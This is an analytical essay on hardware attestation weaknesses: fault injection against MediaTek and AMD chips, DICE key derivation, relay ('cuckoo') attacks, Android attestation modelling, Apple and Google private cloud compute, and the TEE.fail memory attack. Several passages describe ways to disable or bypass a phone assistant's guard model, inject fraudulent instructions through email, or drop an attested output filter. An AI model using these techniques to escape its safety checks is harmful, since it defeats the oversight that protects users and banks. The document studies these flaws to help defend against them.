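Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how the company's security team, the Donjon, attacked the boot ROM of MediaTek's MT6878, a 4-nanometre chip sold as the Dimensity 7300 and used in many Android phones. The team opened a phone and used electromagnetic pulses to disturb the boot ROM while it was checking whether to allow access to restricted memory. One unexpected fault made the chip output the entire ROM, along with its working memory, which helped the team plan the rest of the attack. The team eventually ran its own code at the processor's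 highest privilege level, above Android and its kernel.

Each attempt succeeded between 0.1% and 1% of the time, and the team could make about one attempt per second. Ledger says that success takes "only a matter of a few minutes". If every attempt has the same chance of success p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | Average time to success | Time for a 95% chance of success |
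|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 seconds | About 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | About 17 minutes | About 50 minutes |

Ledger's estimate fits the upper end of its range. Even at the lower end, an owner or a reseller has enough time. The preparation took much longer, from February to early May 2025, but others with the same chip could reuse most of it.

MediaTek did not dispute the result. It replied that electromagnetic fault injection is out of scope for the MT6878 because it designed the chip for consumer products, "not for applications such as finance". It added that products with higher security needs should have their own countermeasures. But the phone's owner might still use it for banking, and the bank counts that owner among its possible attackers. If the bank accepts a phone with this chip, it relies on the chip to resist an attack that MediaTek considers out of scope.

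Ledger recommends secure elements and sells devices built around them, so it benefits from the conclusion that phone processors are unsafe. The technical finding doesn't depend on that advice. Ledger reports taking control of the processor, but not forging an attestation. Forgery is a plausible next step, since code at that level can interfere with both the startup record and the TEE. A secure element in the phone would keep its own keys out of reach, but it would still rely on the main processor for information about how the phone started, so claim A could be true while claim B was false.

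### AMD's firmware TPM

Many PCs have no separate TPM chip. On PCs with AMD processors, a program called a firmware TPM can do the same job. It runs on a small secure processor inside the main chip and stores its encrypted data in the flash memory that also holds the PC's startup firmware.

*faulTPM* (2023), from researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, shows how to extract everything such a TPM holds. The researchers disturbed the secure processor's voltage to obtain a secret unique to that chip. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD faulTPM Exploit Targets Zen 2 and Zen 3 Processors* (2023), the keys protecting the TPM's stored data derive from this secret. An attacker therefore has to disturb the voltage only once. After that, rereading the flash memory is enough to defeat the TPM. The parts cost about $200 and the attacker needs the PC for several hours, according to Tom's Hardware's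 *AMD TPM Exploit*.

The researchers used the attack on BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. If BitLocker relied on the TPM alone, they could decrypt the disk. If it also required a PIN, the disk was only as safe as it would have been with a PIN and no TPM. A strong PIN still helped, but a simpler design that relied on the TPM to check the PIN would have given no protection.

The consequences for attestation are worse than a forged startup record, because an attacker who has the TPM's complete state also has any attestation key stored in it. The attacker could then sign whatever register values the verifier expects, even with the PC switched off.

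In August 2023, AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* confirmed that an attacker with specialised hardware and physical access might compromise the secure processor's startup, and rated the flaw high severity. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2023080879* (2023), an entry in a vulnerability database, rated it low and listed no patch. Much of the disagreement may come from how each weighs the need for physical access. AMD's rating is more useful to a bank whose own customer might be the attacker.

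Researchers have since reported a similar attack on a newer AMD processor, the Zen 4 Ryzen 8600G. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot*, which reproduces an AMD notice, describes the attack, which uses voltage fault injection. TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* reports that the older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors have an unpatchable ROM flaw that makes the attack simpler.

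AMD has been able to repair other flaws. TechSpot reports that AMD released firmware updates after Intel researchers found that the TPM's reference code could read beyond the end of its data. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists mitigations from December 2025 for a physical attack on the security processor in its server chips, even though AMD does not expect the product to withstand such attacks. A manufacturer can therefore sometimes fix a flaw exploited through physical access, depending on whether it can still change the code involved and what the attacker has already copied.

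### Keys that change with the code

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method standardised by the Trusted Computing Group, makes many of these flaws repairable. DICE gives each stage of startup a secret that depends on the exact code of that stage and every earlier stage. Android's Remote Key Provisioning uses layered keys of this kind.

DICE uses a key derivation function, or KDF, which combines a secret with some other input to produce a new secret. Anyone who knows both inputs can compute the result, but nobody can practically work backwards from the result to the original secret. Let L₀ be the first code that the manufacturer can update, L₁ the code that L₀ starts, and so on. H is again the hash function. Then:

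s₀ = KDF(device secret, H(L₀))

sᵢ₊₁ = KDF(sᵢ, H(Lᵢ₊₁))

When the device starts:

1. The boot ROM hashes L₀, computes s₀ from the device secret, and blocks access to the device secret until the next restart.
2. L₀ receives s₀, hashes L₁ and computes s₁. It also uses s₀ to derive a signing key, and signs a certificate for the key that L₁ will use.
3. L₀ erases s₀, passes s₁ to L₁ and starts it. L₁ repeats the procedure for the next stage.

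Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in L₁ and reads s₁. The attacker can compute s₂ for any software they like, so nothing above L₁ is trustworthy. The manufacturer then releases a corrected version, L₁′. At the next start, L₀ computes

s₁′ = KDF(s₀, H(L₁′))

The attacker can hash the published update but cannot compute s₁′, because that also requires s₀, which L₀ erased before L₁ ran. Updating the device therefore gives it a new key without anyone having to send one.

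It also lets the verifier confirm that the device installed the update. A compromised L₁ could display a message that the update had succeeded and keep running. But L₀ would still hash the old code at each start, so the device would never obtain s₁′ or a certificate for the key derived from it. By contrast, if a phone's bootloader only reports the date of its last patch, a compromised bootloader can report a later date.

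The verifier still has to reject the old L₁, because the attacker has a copy of s₁ and can keep signing with the key derived from it. An owner could reinstall the old version and get s₁ back, unless the device prevents it. The device also needs a safe way to move any data it encrypted under the old secret.

If a flaw in the boot ROM exposes the device secret, an update doesn't help. The attacker can compute s₀ and s₁ for the current software, and when the manufacturer replaces both stages, the attacker can hash the new files and compute

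s₀′ = KDF(device secret, H(L₀′))

s₁′ = KDF(s₀′, H(L₁′))

They can do this on another computer, without access to the device, for every update the manufacturer ever releases.

| Location of the flaw | What the attacker can compute | Effect of an update | What the verifier has to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | s₁ and everything after it | New secrets that the attacker cannot compute | The old L₁ |
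| L₀ | s₀ and everything after it | New secrets that the attacker cannot compute | The old L₀ |
| Boot ROM, with the device secret exposed | Every secret, past and future | None | The device |

A boot ROM flaw does not necessarily expose the device secret, because the hardware might let the ROM use the secret in a calculation but not read it. An attacker who controls the ROM could still supply the approved hash and obtain s₀ for approved code while running something else. They would need physical access to the device again for each new version of L₀. That requirement makes the attack less useful to a thief who no longer has the phone, but it makes little difference to an owner.

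*faulTPM* is a practical example of the worse outcome, because the extracted secret also decrypts whatever the TPM stores later. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a similar case from March 2026, in which a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake chips. The key was stored in hardware fuses, which no update can rewrite.

The MT6878 has a repairable flaw as well as the one Ledger found in its boot ROM. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists 35 chips affected by a logic error in the preloader, the stage that runs immediately after the ROM. The error could let someone read identifiers unique to the device. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds*, Ledger's team used the flaw to extract the keys that protect a phone's storage and estimated that it might affect a quarter of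 Android phones. Android Authority reports that the team broke into a CMF Phone 1 this way in 45 seconds.

MediaTek rates the flaw as medium severity and says it knows of no attacks that use it. It gave phone makers patches at least two months before publishing the bulletin. The patches can repair the preloader, although the boot ROM can never be changed. A patch prevents further theft, but a stolen key stays compromised unless the phone replaces it. DICE replaces the key automatically if the key depends on the preloader's code. If the key depends only on a fixed secret in the chip, the patched phone will derive the same key again.

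### Between startup and payment

Even with a sound boot ROM and correctly derived keys, attestation only shows how a phone started. Malware that later exploits a bug in the approved kernel can stop the running assistant from consulting the guard model, and the phone will still report a green boot state. DICE has the same limitation because the malware doesn't change the files that the phone hashed at startup, so the secrets derived from those hashes stay the same.

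Runtime checks can cover part of the time after startup. For instance, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash each program file before running it and add the hash to a TPM register. Programs start in a different order each day, so the register has no single correct final value, and the device sends a log of all the hashes. The verifier recalculates the register from the log, compares the result with the value the TPM signed, and looks up every entry.

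If malware arrives as a program file, the device records the file's hash before running it. The malware can't later remove that log entry without causing a mismatch between the log and the register. But malware that enters through a bug in a running program may never exist as a file to be hashed, and once it controls the kernel, it can also prevent further measurements. Runtime measurement would also make the verifier's job harder, because it would require a reference value for every version of every program on the device. Unmitigated Risk argues that TPMs had less effect than their designers hoped because nobody built the infrastructure to distribute and maintain reference values at scale, even for the boot chain alone.

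Another kind of check uses software outside the ordinary operating system, for example in the TEE, to hash the kernel's code in memory at intervals. This works for code, which should stay the same while the phone runs, but works poorly for data, which changes constantly and has no single correct hash. The setting that turns on the guard model and the permission to make a payment may each be one bit of data.

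Malware can also avoid periodic checks by finishing quickly. Suppose a check runs every 10 minutes and the malware needs 30 seconds to change the assistant, send a payment order and restore the original memory. If the malware starts at a random moment, a check has a 5% chance of catching it (30 seconds out of 600). If it can predict the checks, the chance falls to zero, so the checks should come at irregular times.

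More frequent attestation helps with changes that the record captures. The bank could require a new attestation for every payment instead of relying on the one from registration. It would then notice if the owner had since restarted the phone with an unlocked bootloader, and it would recheck the revocation list each time. If such a change happens at a random time, it goes unnoticed for an average of 12 hours with daily attestation and 30 minutes with hourly attestation. But if malware leaves the record unchanged, more frequent attestation won't reveal it.

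The bank could ask for a restart before large payments, which would remove malware that exists only in memory and produce a new startup record. This works only if the phone really restarts, and Kaspersky warns that a system compromised through the Qualcomm flaw may simulate a reboot. It says only a complete loss of power, including an empty battery, guarantees a clean start. A TPM includes a count of its resets in the statements it signs, so a verifier may be able to detect a simulated reboot on a PC. Android's attestation has no such count. A restart also would not help against prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction in an email misdirects the assistant, because the email would still be in the inbox afterward.

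## A healthy device answering for a compromised one

The attacks so far needed a leaked key, a flaw in the device or malware that arrived after startup, but an owner with two phones may not need any of these. Suppose the owner removes the guard model from a new phone and keeps an old phone unmodified. When the bank's verifier sends a challenge, the new phone forwards it to the old phone, which signs an accurate statement about itself. The new phone returns that statement to the bank. The bank will find nothing wrong unless it also checks which app asked for the statement.

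*Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023) defines a relay attack as using a valid device's evidence to attest a compromised device, and treats resistance to it as critical for any attestation protocol.

### Parno's cuckoo attack

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her PC is safe before she types secrets into it, and she has a small trusted gadget that can check a TPM's signatures. Malware on the PC passes the gadget's messages to a TPM in the attacker's machine. The manufacturer's certificate proves that the answer came from a genuine TPM, but not which computer contains it, so Alice trusts the PC and the malware captures what she types.

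Parno wrote Alice's reasoning in formal logic and derived a contradiction. Her PC claims to contain the attacker's TPM. If she accepts the claim, that TPM is in a physically secure computer, so she can trust both the TPM and the PC. But the TPM is really in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so she can trust neither. The faulty rule is

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In words, if computer c claims to contain TPM t, then it does.

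Disconnecting the PC from the network does not solve the problem, because the attacker has physical possession of the other TPM and could extract its key in advance and include it in the malware. Removing the malware first is circular, because Alice wanted to use the TPM to find out whether there was any.

De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, describe a confidential meeting whose host asks each guest's phone to attest that its microphone is off. A guest's phone can record the meeting and forward the request to an accomplice's phone, whose microphone is off. Connecting the guest's phone by cable doesn't help, because it can still contact the accomplice's phone over another channel. The accomplice's secure hardware works correctly, but it can't distinguish a relayed request from a direct one.

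### What the Birmingham analysis found

*Symbolic Modelling of Remote Attestation Protocols for Device and App Integrity* (Aldoseri, Chothia and colleagues, 2023) models the attestation systems used on Android phones: two versions of Samsung's Knox attestation, the software and hardware versions of Google's SafetyNet, and Android Key Attestation, which the bank in the example uses. The study used the Tamarin Prover, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds a sequence of messages that violates it.

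In Aldoseri and colleagues' model, the attacker can intercept and change network messages, unlock phones' bootloaders and install altered apps, but cannot break the cryptography or the secure hardware, or take over a phone while it is running. They call these limits strong assumptions that may not always hold.

They tested four main properties:

- **Integrity:** if the server accepts a report, the genuine app produced it on an untampered phone.
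- **Secrecy:** the attacker cannot obtain an acceptable report before the server has checked it.
- **Uniqueness:** the server never accepts the same report twice.
- **Recentness:** the phone created the report after the server asked for it.

| System | Integrity | Secrecy | Uniqueness | Recentness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet, software | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| SafetyNet, hardware | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
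| Knox, version 2 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Knox, version 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Android Key Attestation, as then documented | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Knox version 2 was vulnerable to a relay because its report described the phone but not the app that had requested it. Any app on an untampered phone could therefore request a report and pass it to a tampered phone, which could present it as its own. Version 3 prevents this by including the app's name and signature in the report. Samsung accepted the flaw in theory but asked for a working demonstration. The researchers could not build one because Samsung provides the development kit only under a non-disclosure agreement. Samsung later told them that only version 3 works with Android 13.

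Android Key Attestation failed because an attacker could replay an old report. Google's recommended procedure left out the server's challenge. The report contained a time, but the phone's operating system supplied it, so a compromised system could give a future date and save the report for later. When the researchers added a challenge to the model, all four properties held. Google accepted the finding and agreed to correct its documentation.

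Even when all four properties hold, the bank doesn't learn which phone its customer is using. The integrity property requires only that some untampered phone running the genuine app produced the report. This requirement still makes the owner's relay harder, because the old phone in the drawer must now run the genuine assistant app, which answers the bank's challenges itself and isn't designed to answer them for another phone.

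### Relayed attestations in 2026

In January 2026, Guardsquare reported that some developers in the Android modification community were relaying attestation requests to remote helper phones. These helpers only appear healthy. Some hold a leaked factory key, while others have a startup flaw that makes the secure hardware report a locked bootloader. The attacker also controls the helper's operating system, so the helper can misreport which app made the request. This defeats the kind of check that fixed Knox. The attack doesn't contradict the Birmingham results, because both kinds of helper violate the model's assumptions.

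Relaying keeps a leaked key private and lets one phone with a startup flaw answer for many phones without that flaw. If Google revokes the helper's key, the operator can replace the helper without changing the other phones. Guardsquare expects Remote Key Provisioning to end relays that use leaked factory keys, but not those that use phones with startup flaws. Guardsquare doesn't estimate how common either kind of relay is.

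### Fresh challenges and attested keys

A fresh challenge prevents replay but not a relay, since the helper receives the new number and signs it.

A relay is harder to run because the bank already requires the attested key to sign every payment order. If the helper created the key, the private key stays in the helper's secure hardware, so the modified phone needs the helper for every payment. Aldoseri and colleagues use the same property to protect an app's code. Their server encrypts the code so that only the phone with the attested key can decrypt it. On a Samsung A73, the whole exchange took 2.74 seconds on average. They argue that a phone that can still use its key is intact, because unlocking the bootloader erases the phone's keys. They acknowledge that this fails if an attacker takes over the phone while it is running.

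Keeping a helper online is easy, though, because the owner can leave the old phone on a charger. The helper doesn't need to be compromised either. Suppose the altered assistant on the new phone reads a fraudulent email and, to pay the invoice, sends the old phone only an instruction to pay a certain amount to a certain account. The genuine assistant on the old phone passes the instruction to its guard model, which finds nothing harmful, and signs the order. The bank receives a valid order from an approved phone, but the guard model never checked the email.

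Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) argues that identity problems, including impersonation, can be reduced to secure key storage and access control. These protections stop a stranger from posing as the customer, because the stranger cannot use the customer's key. But they don't stop customers from using their own key on behalf of another device.

A protocol can also check that the parts of an attestation come from the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), one component in the TEE encrypts the verifier's challenge, and another has to decrypt it. Each derives the key from the hardware it runs on, so decryption fails if they are on different machines. This prevents an attacker from combining evidence from a healthy machine with an application on a compromised one. The check would not reveal an application running entirely on the old phone in the drawer and taking instructions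 from the new one.

### Measuring the delay

A relayed message has to travel further, so the verifier could try to detect the extra time. Brands and Chaum introduced this idea, called distance bounding, in 1994. As *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) explains, the verifier sends a series of challenges and measures how quickly the other device responds. If t is the measured time, p the time the device needs to compute its answer, and c the speed of light, the device's distance is at most

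d = c × (t − p) / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, enough for a round trip of 150 km each way. An error of one millisecond in p therefore changes the estimated distance by 150 km.

Secure hardware takes much longer than that to sign a statement. In *Catching the Cuckoo*, Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011) found that a TPM in a desktop PC took about 148.8 seconds to produce 200 signed statements, or 744 milliseconds each. The table compares this with the minimum delay that a relay adds.

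| Distance to the helper | Minimum added delay | Share of a 744-millisecond signature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 nanoseconds | 0.000003% |
| 15 km | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.013% |
| 150 km | 1 millisecond | 0.13% |
| 1,500 km | 10 milliseconds | 1.3% |

Newer hardware is faster, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that signing times still vary too much for distance bounding, which tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds. Secure elements can also be slow. *KeyDroid* found that Android's StrongBox took about three seconds to encrypt one mebibyte of data, although this was encryption rather than signing. *simTPM* (2019), a design that puts a TPM on a phone's SIM card, considered a limit of 721 microseconds for messages between the card and the phone's startup code. A remote device that answered instantly could meet that limit from 108 km away.

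Fink and colleagues nevertheless argue that timing can expose a relay at a public kiosk. The user inserts a smart card that stores how long that kiosk normally takes to sign. The card requests 200 signatures in a row, so any delay from a relay occurs 200 times. They calculated that an extra 0.82 milliseconds in total would be detectable. That is about 4 microseconds per signature, the delay added by a helper 600 metres away. The attacker would need a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second, which they expect would require a visible cable.

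This is a useful counterexample, but it depends on very regular timing. Of the 398 honest TPM runs that Fink and colleagues list, 46 finished about 4 milliseconds or more after the main group. A limit of 0.82 milliseconds would have rejected those runs, about 12%. They acknowledge that false alarms are likely, and they had not yet tested the card and the TPM together.

The bank's position is much worse. It would be timing an unfamiliar phone over a mobile network. If the network delay varies by 20 milliseconds, the distance is uncertain by 3,000 km. The bank also can't ask a customer to wait two and a half minutes for each payment.

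More precise timing would require special radios and clocks connected securely to the root of trust, which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues said ordinary devices lacked in 2020. Even perfect timing would not identify the phone, because the old phone may be in the same room as the new one, and both would pass.

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) proposes attaching a small trusted device to a computer to check that the hardware answering is nearby. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that this device has to remain intact in an untrusted environment. A simpler problem for the bank is that a dishonest owner could attach the device to the healthy machine.

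### One key behind many customers

The bank could instead look for one helper device supplying attestations for many phones. Guardsquare recommends checking whether notably different devices share a remotely provisioned key, since each such key should belong to one phone.

How easily a bank can detect a helper device depends on the kind of key. Suppose 100,000 phones share a factory key and 1% of their owners use the bank. The bank would expect about 1,000 registrations under that key, and a helper that added 50 more would be hard to notice. With Remote Key Provisioning, 50 customers on one key would be obvious. A careful operator might avoid this by using a different key for each customer, since the operator controls Android on the helper and Android decides which key an app gets. Google might then notice that one phone was requesting many keys, but the bank would not.

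None of this catches the owner with two phones. The bank sees one customer and one key, as it would with an honest phone.

### When the owner is checking

The problem is different for an owner who has bought a phone from a reseller and wants to know whether its safety layer is intact. The owner has no reason to cheat and is holding the phone, but can't check a digital signature without help. *Presence Attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives the owner a second, trusted computer, such as a laptop. The paper separates two questions: whether a genuine root of trust is answering, and whether it is in this phone. Asking the phone to display its public key does not answer the second question, because malware can display any key.

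Parno thought the most secure solution was a dedicated port connected directly to the TPM. Since manufacturers were unlikely to add one, he preferred a printed code that the owner could enter into the trusted gadget, with the code derived from the TPM's public key. A printed code suits a permanent key, but not Android's shared or short-lived attestation keys. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that when keys are short-lived, the owner has to identify the device again in each session.

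Zhang and colleagues propose using the phone's surroundings instead. The phone can report its location, photograph a scene that the owner chooses, or exchange messages with the laptop through their screens and cameras. But a nearby helper can report almost the same location, and an accomplice can display the chosen scene on another screen for the helper to photograph. The screen-and-camera exchange is more secure because relaying images adds a measurable delay, but the owner has to position the two devices carefully.

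De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues use a fingerprint as the challenge:

1. The laptop scans the owner's finger and uses the scan to conceal a random number.
2. It sends the concealed number to the root of trust that is answering.
3. The owner puts the same finger on the phone's sensor, which has a direct connection to the phone's own root of trust.
4. The root of trust uses the new scan to recover the number, then signs it.

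A remote helper receives the concealed number but cannot recover it without the owner's finger. The method does not require an enrolled fingerprint, and the owner can use a different finger each time. It fails if the attacker already has a usable copy of the chosen finger's print.

The same researchers describe a version for a distant verifier such as a bank, in which a phone the verifier has already identified scans the finger on its behalf. This still relies on the owner to touch the right phone, and an owner who wants to deceive the bank can touch the old phone instead.

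## The TEE.fail attack on server chips and the cloud half of an assistant

When the phone assistant sends a hard request to a data centre, the phone becomes the relying party. The server must prove what software it is running before the phone releases the owner's emails, calendar and instructions. The bank is not involved in this check, even though the server's answer may become a payment order.

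The server has to decrypt a request before the model can process it, so encrypting the request in transit isn't enough. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers that Apple introduced in 2024 for its assistant features, explains that this rules out end-to-end encryption, where a service passes on data it can't read. An ordinary cloud service can promise not to store the data, but its users can't verify that it keeps that promise. Apple gives the example of an administrator who accidentally copies personal data while backing up a server during an outage.

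Much of this data used to stay on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) mentions audio, end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the screen.

Both companies therefore use attested servers. Server processors can have TEEs too, and the newer ones protect a whole virtual machine from its host computer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes their purpose as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

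### How an Apple device checks a server

Apple built its original servers, which it calls nodes, around its own chips, with the same Secure Enclave and checked startup as an iPhone. A node runs only code that Apple has signed, and administrators can't log in to it remotely. The check works as follows:

1. Apple photographs a node's components at high resolution in the factory, seals the node and activates a tamper switch. After more checks in the data centre, Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret in the node's Secure Enclave.
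2. Apple publishes the measurements of every software release in a log, from which it cannot remove an entry unnoticed. It also publishes the software, so that researchers can inspect it.
3. When a device has a hard request, a load balancer offers it a small set of nodes. The load balancer doesn't know who is asking, and a relay that another company runs hides the device's network address.
4. The device checks the nodes' certificates and compares their attested measurements with the log.
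5. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed can read it. A node answers, then deletes the data.

The log supplies the reference values in public. Apple still decides which software to approve, but outsiders can see what it approved.

Ernst & Young (2026) audited how nodes got their certificates in the year to 30 April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Each node has to pass five checks before it gets a certificate. But Apple relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security at some sites, and the audit did not examine their work. Ernst & Young also gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services. The audit is therefore evidence that the nodes are genuine, but not evidence of whether the model's filters work.

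A correct attestation can also describe flawed software. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Private Cloud Compute had a path traversal flaw, a mistake that lets software reach files outside the folder it should stay in. The researcher received $150,000 for the finding, and Apple has since fixed the flaw, according to SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*. Because the flaw was in approved software, a node with the flaw could still have matched the log exactly.

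Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a node, so it tries to limit what one node is worth. As an illustration with invented numbers, take 10,000 nodes, one of them compromised, and let each device encrypt each request for three nodes picked at random. The compromised node can read 3 in 10,000 requests, or 0.03%. For an owner who makes 50 requests a day, the chance that the node can read at least one of them within 30 days is

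1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 36%

The attacker can't choose which owners or requests reach the compromised node. That protects a politician whose mail somebody wants to read well, but it is weaker protection against theft. If a million people each make 50 requests a day, the node answers about 5,000 of those requests, and a thief willing to steal from anyone could put a fraudulent payment into any of the answers.

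### Google's check

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's phones send requests to a front-end server, which passes them through other servers to the model. The front end and the servers that organise the work run in virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for servers. The model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an audit by the security firm NCC Group for Google. It describes another set of protected servers, the AI Safety Modules, which check each answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone. Part of the assistant's safety layer therefore runs in the data centre, and the phone relies on server attestation to confirm that this part is running.

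The phone relies on Borg Prime, the system that manages all the work on Google's network, to verify the AMD chip's evidence instead of examining it itself. The phone encrypts its data with a built-in Google public key, so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key and uses it only for a front-end server that presents a valid token. Borg Prime issues that token after checking the server's attestation.

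Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against outsiders and rogue employees, but that "Google, as a whole organization" could still expose the data. For example, Borg Prime could issue a token to an altered front end that copies everything it receives. They consider this risk unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs, which have to process the data in readable form. Cryptography that computes on hidden data is practical for small tasks, such as signing, but a model's answer takes millions to billions of times more computation.

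The audit took 100 person-days and left out the SEV-SNP platform. Google publishes hashes of the server software, and in November 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence as well.

Apple's design is easier for outsiders to check because the user's device compares measurements with a public log. But Apple makes the chip, the node's software and the comparison code on the device, so its users also have to trust Apple.

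### Apple requests on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres, including those that involve complex reasoning or "agentic tool-use", such as paying a bill. The servers handling these requests use Intel processors with TDX (Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP), Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the GPUs are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host computers so that outsiders can inspect it.

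Apple still approves all the Private Cloud Compute software that its devices will trust, and it keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Some protections were not ready at the announcement. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple planned to add the full set gradually during beta testing.

Apple designed the chips in the original nodes and chose the buildings that housed them. Now Google has physical control of some machines that process Apple users' data. Those machines rely partly on an Intel chip, of the kind TEE.fail attacks, to keep Google from accessing that data.

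### What encrypted memory still reveals

A TEE decrypts data only inside the processor. Most of the data is in memory modules, small circuit boards that plug into slots near the processor, so the processor encrypts everything it writes there:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

E is the encryption function, and the address is the location in memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence for organisations that use TEEs, explains that this encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext.

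An observer can therefore tell when two values are equal without decrypting them. If a server records at one address whether the owner has approved a payment, and nothing stored alongside it changes, the observer sees one pattern for "yes" and another for "no". They can see each time the value changes, and if they learn which pattern means "yes", they can read the value from then on.

The leak matters when a program keeps using the same few values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as building a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext for such "low entropy" data. Long random values reveal little this way because they almost never repeat.

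Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided the problem by also mixing in a number that changed with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the server version dropped this protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. If a processor kept one changing number for every 64 bytes, it would need about 8 million of them for 512 megabytes and about 17 billion for a terabyte, and it would have to look one up on every memory read.

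### Reading the memory for under $1,000

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). They built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals that pass through.

Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They captured the data with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals. The price matters because companies that rely on TEEs had often argued that such attacks need expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

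The attacker also needs full control of the server's ordinary software. The interposer could watch only one memory channel, and an Intel server with these protections has at least eight memory modules. The researchers therefore changed the operating system's kernel to send the data they wanted to the module they were watching. They also forced the processor to use that module instead of its internal cache, and paused the protected program at chosen moments. The server's operator could do all this, but a cleaner who installed an interposer could not do it alone.

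They aimed at the moment when a program signs something. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The program picks a fresh secret number k, derives r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is the hash of the message and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get the private key:

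d = r⁻¹ (s·k − h) mod n

To compute r quickly, the program prepares a small table and uses a few bits of k at a time to look up entries in it. If it used four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit k would take 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, then matched every lookup to an entry. Each match gave them a few more bits of k, and one signing operation was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

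Two related attacks became public earlier in 2025. WireTap, by the same group, used the same method to read encrypted memory on Intel's older 3rd Gen Xeon servers. Battering RAM used an interposer to make several addresses point to one memory location, and used the overlap to extract secrets.

### One key behind both of Intel's systems

Intel sells two kinds of TEE for servers. SGX protects a single program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine. In both, a small Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds a provisioning key that Intel has certified for the machine. This key certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports that a verifier checks.

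Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX and TDX attestation "rely on a single source of trust", the Provisioning Certification Enclave. They extracted its provisioning key, which let them approve their own attestation keys and forge any SGX or TDX report for software running without protection. Requiring both an SGX report and a TDX report from the same server would not help, because the stolen key could produce both.

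Requiring up-to-date software doesn't help either. TEE.fail extracted the attestation key from a machine with the status UpToDate, the fully trusted result in Intel's system. A forger with a leaked Android factory key has to lie about the phone's patch level, but this machine really did have the patches installed.

The researchers say that the extracted key lets them sign false attestation data on any processor, not only the one it came from. An attacker could buy one suitable server, extract its key at home, and run the fake service on ordinary rented machines. Revoking that key would stop the forgeries, but someone would first have to discover the theft.

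### Forged servers and a borrowed GPU

The demonstration closest to an AI assistant involved dstack, a software kit from Phala Network that lets developers run existing programs in TDX with few changes. Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX attestations to break dstack's guarantees for every application that relies on it. They then took an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without a TEE.

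This relay works like the one in the two-phone example, with a GPU in place of the old phone. The GPU's statement was genuine, and the researchers did not extract a key from Nvidia's chip. Genuine software in a TDX virtual machine could have checked that the GPU was in the same computer, but a verifier can't rely on that check if the report about the software is forged.

A dishonest operator could do the same to save money. It could run a smaller model under the name of a larger one, or leave out the output filter, and still show every customer valid evidence for the CPU and the GPU. It could also read the prompts.

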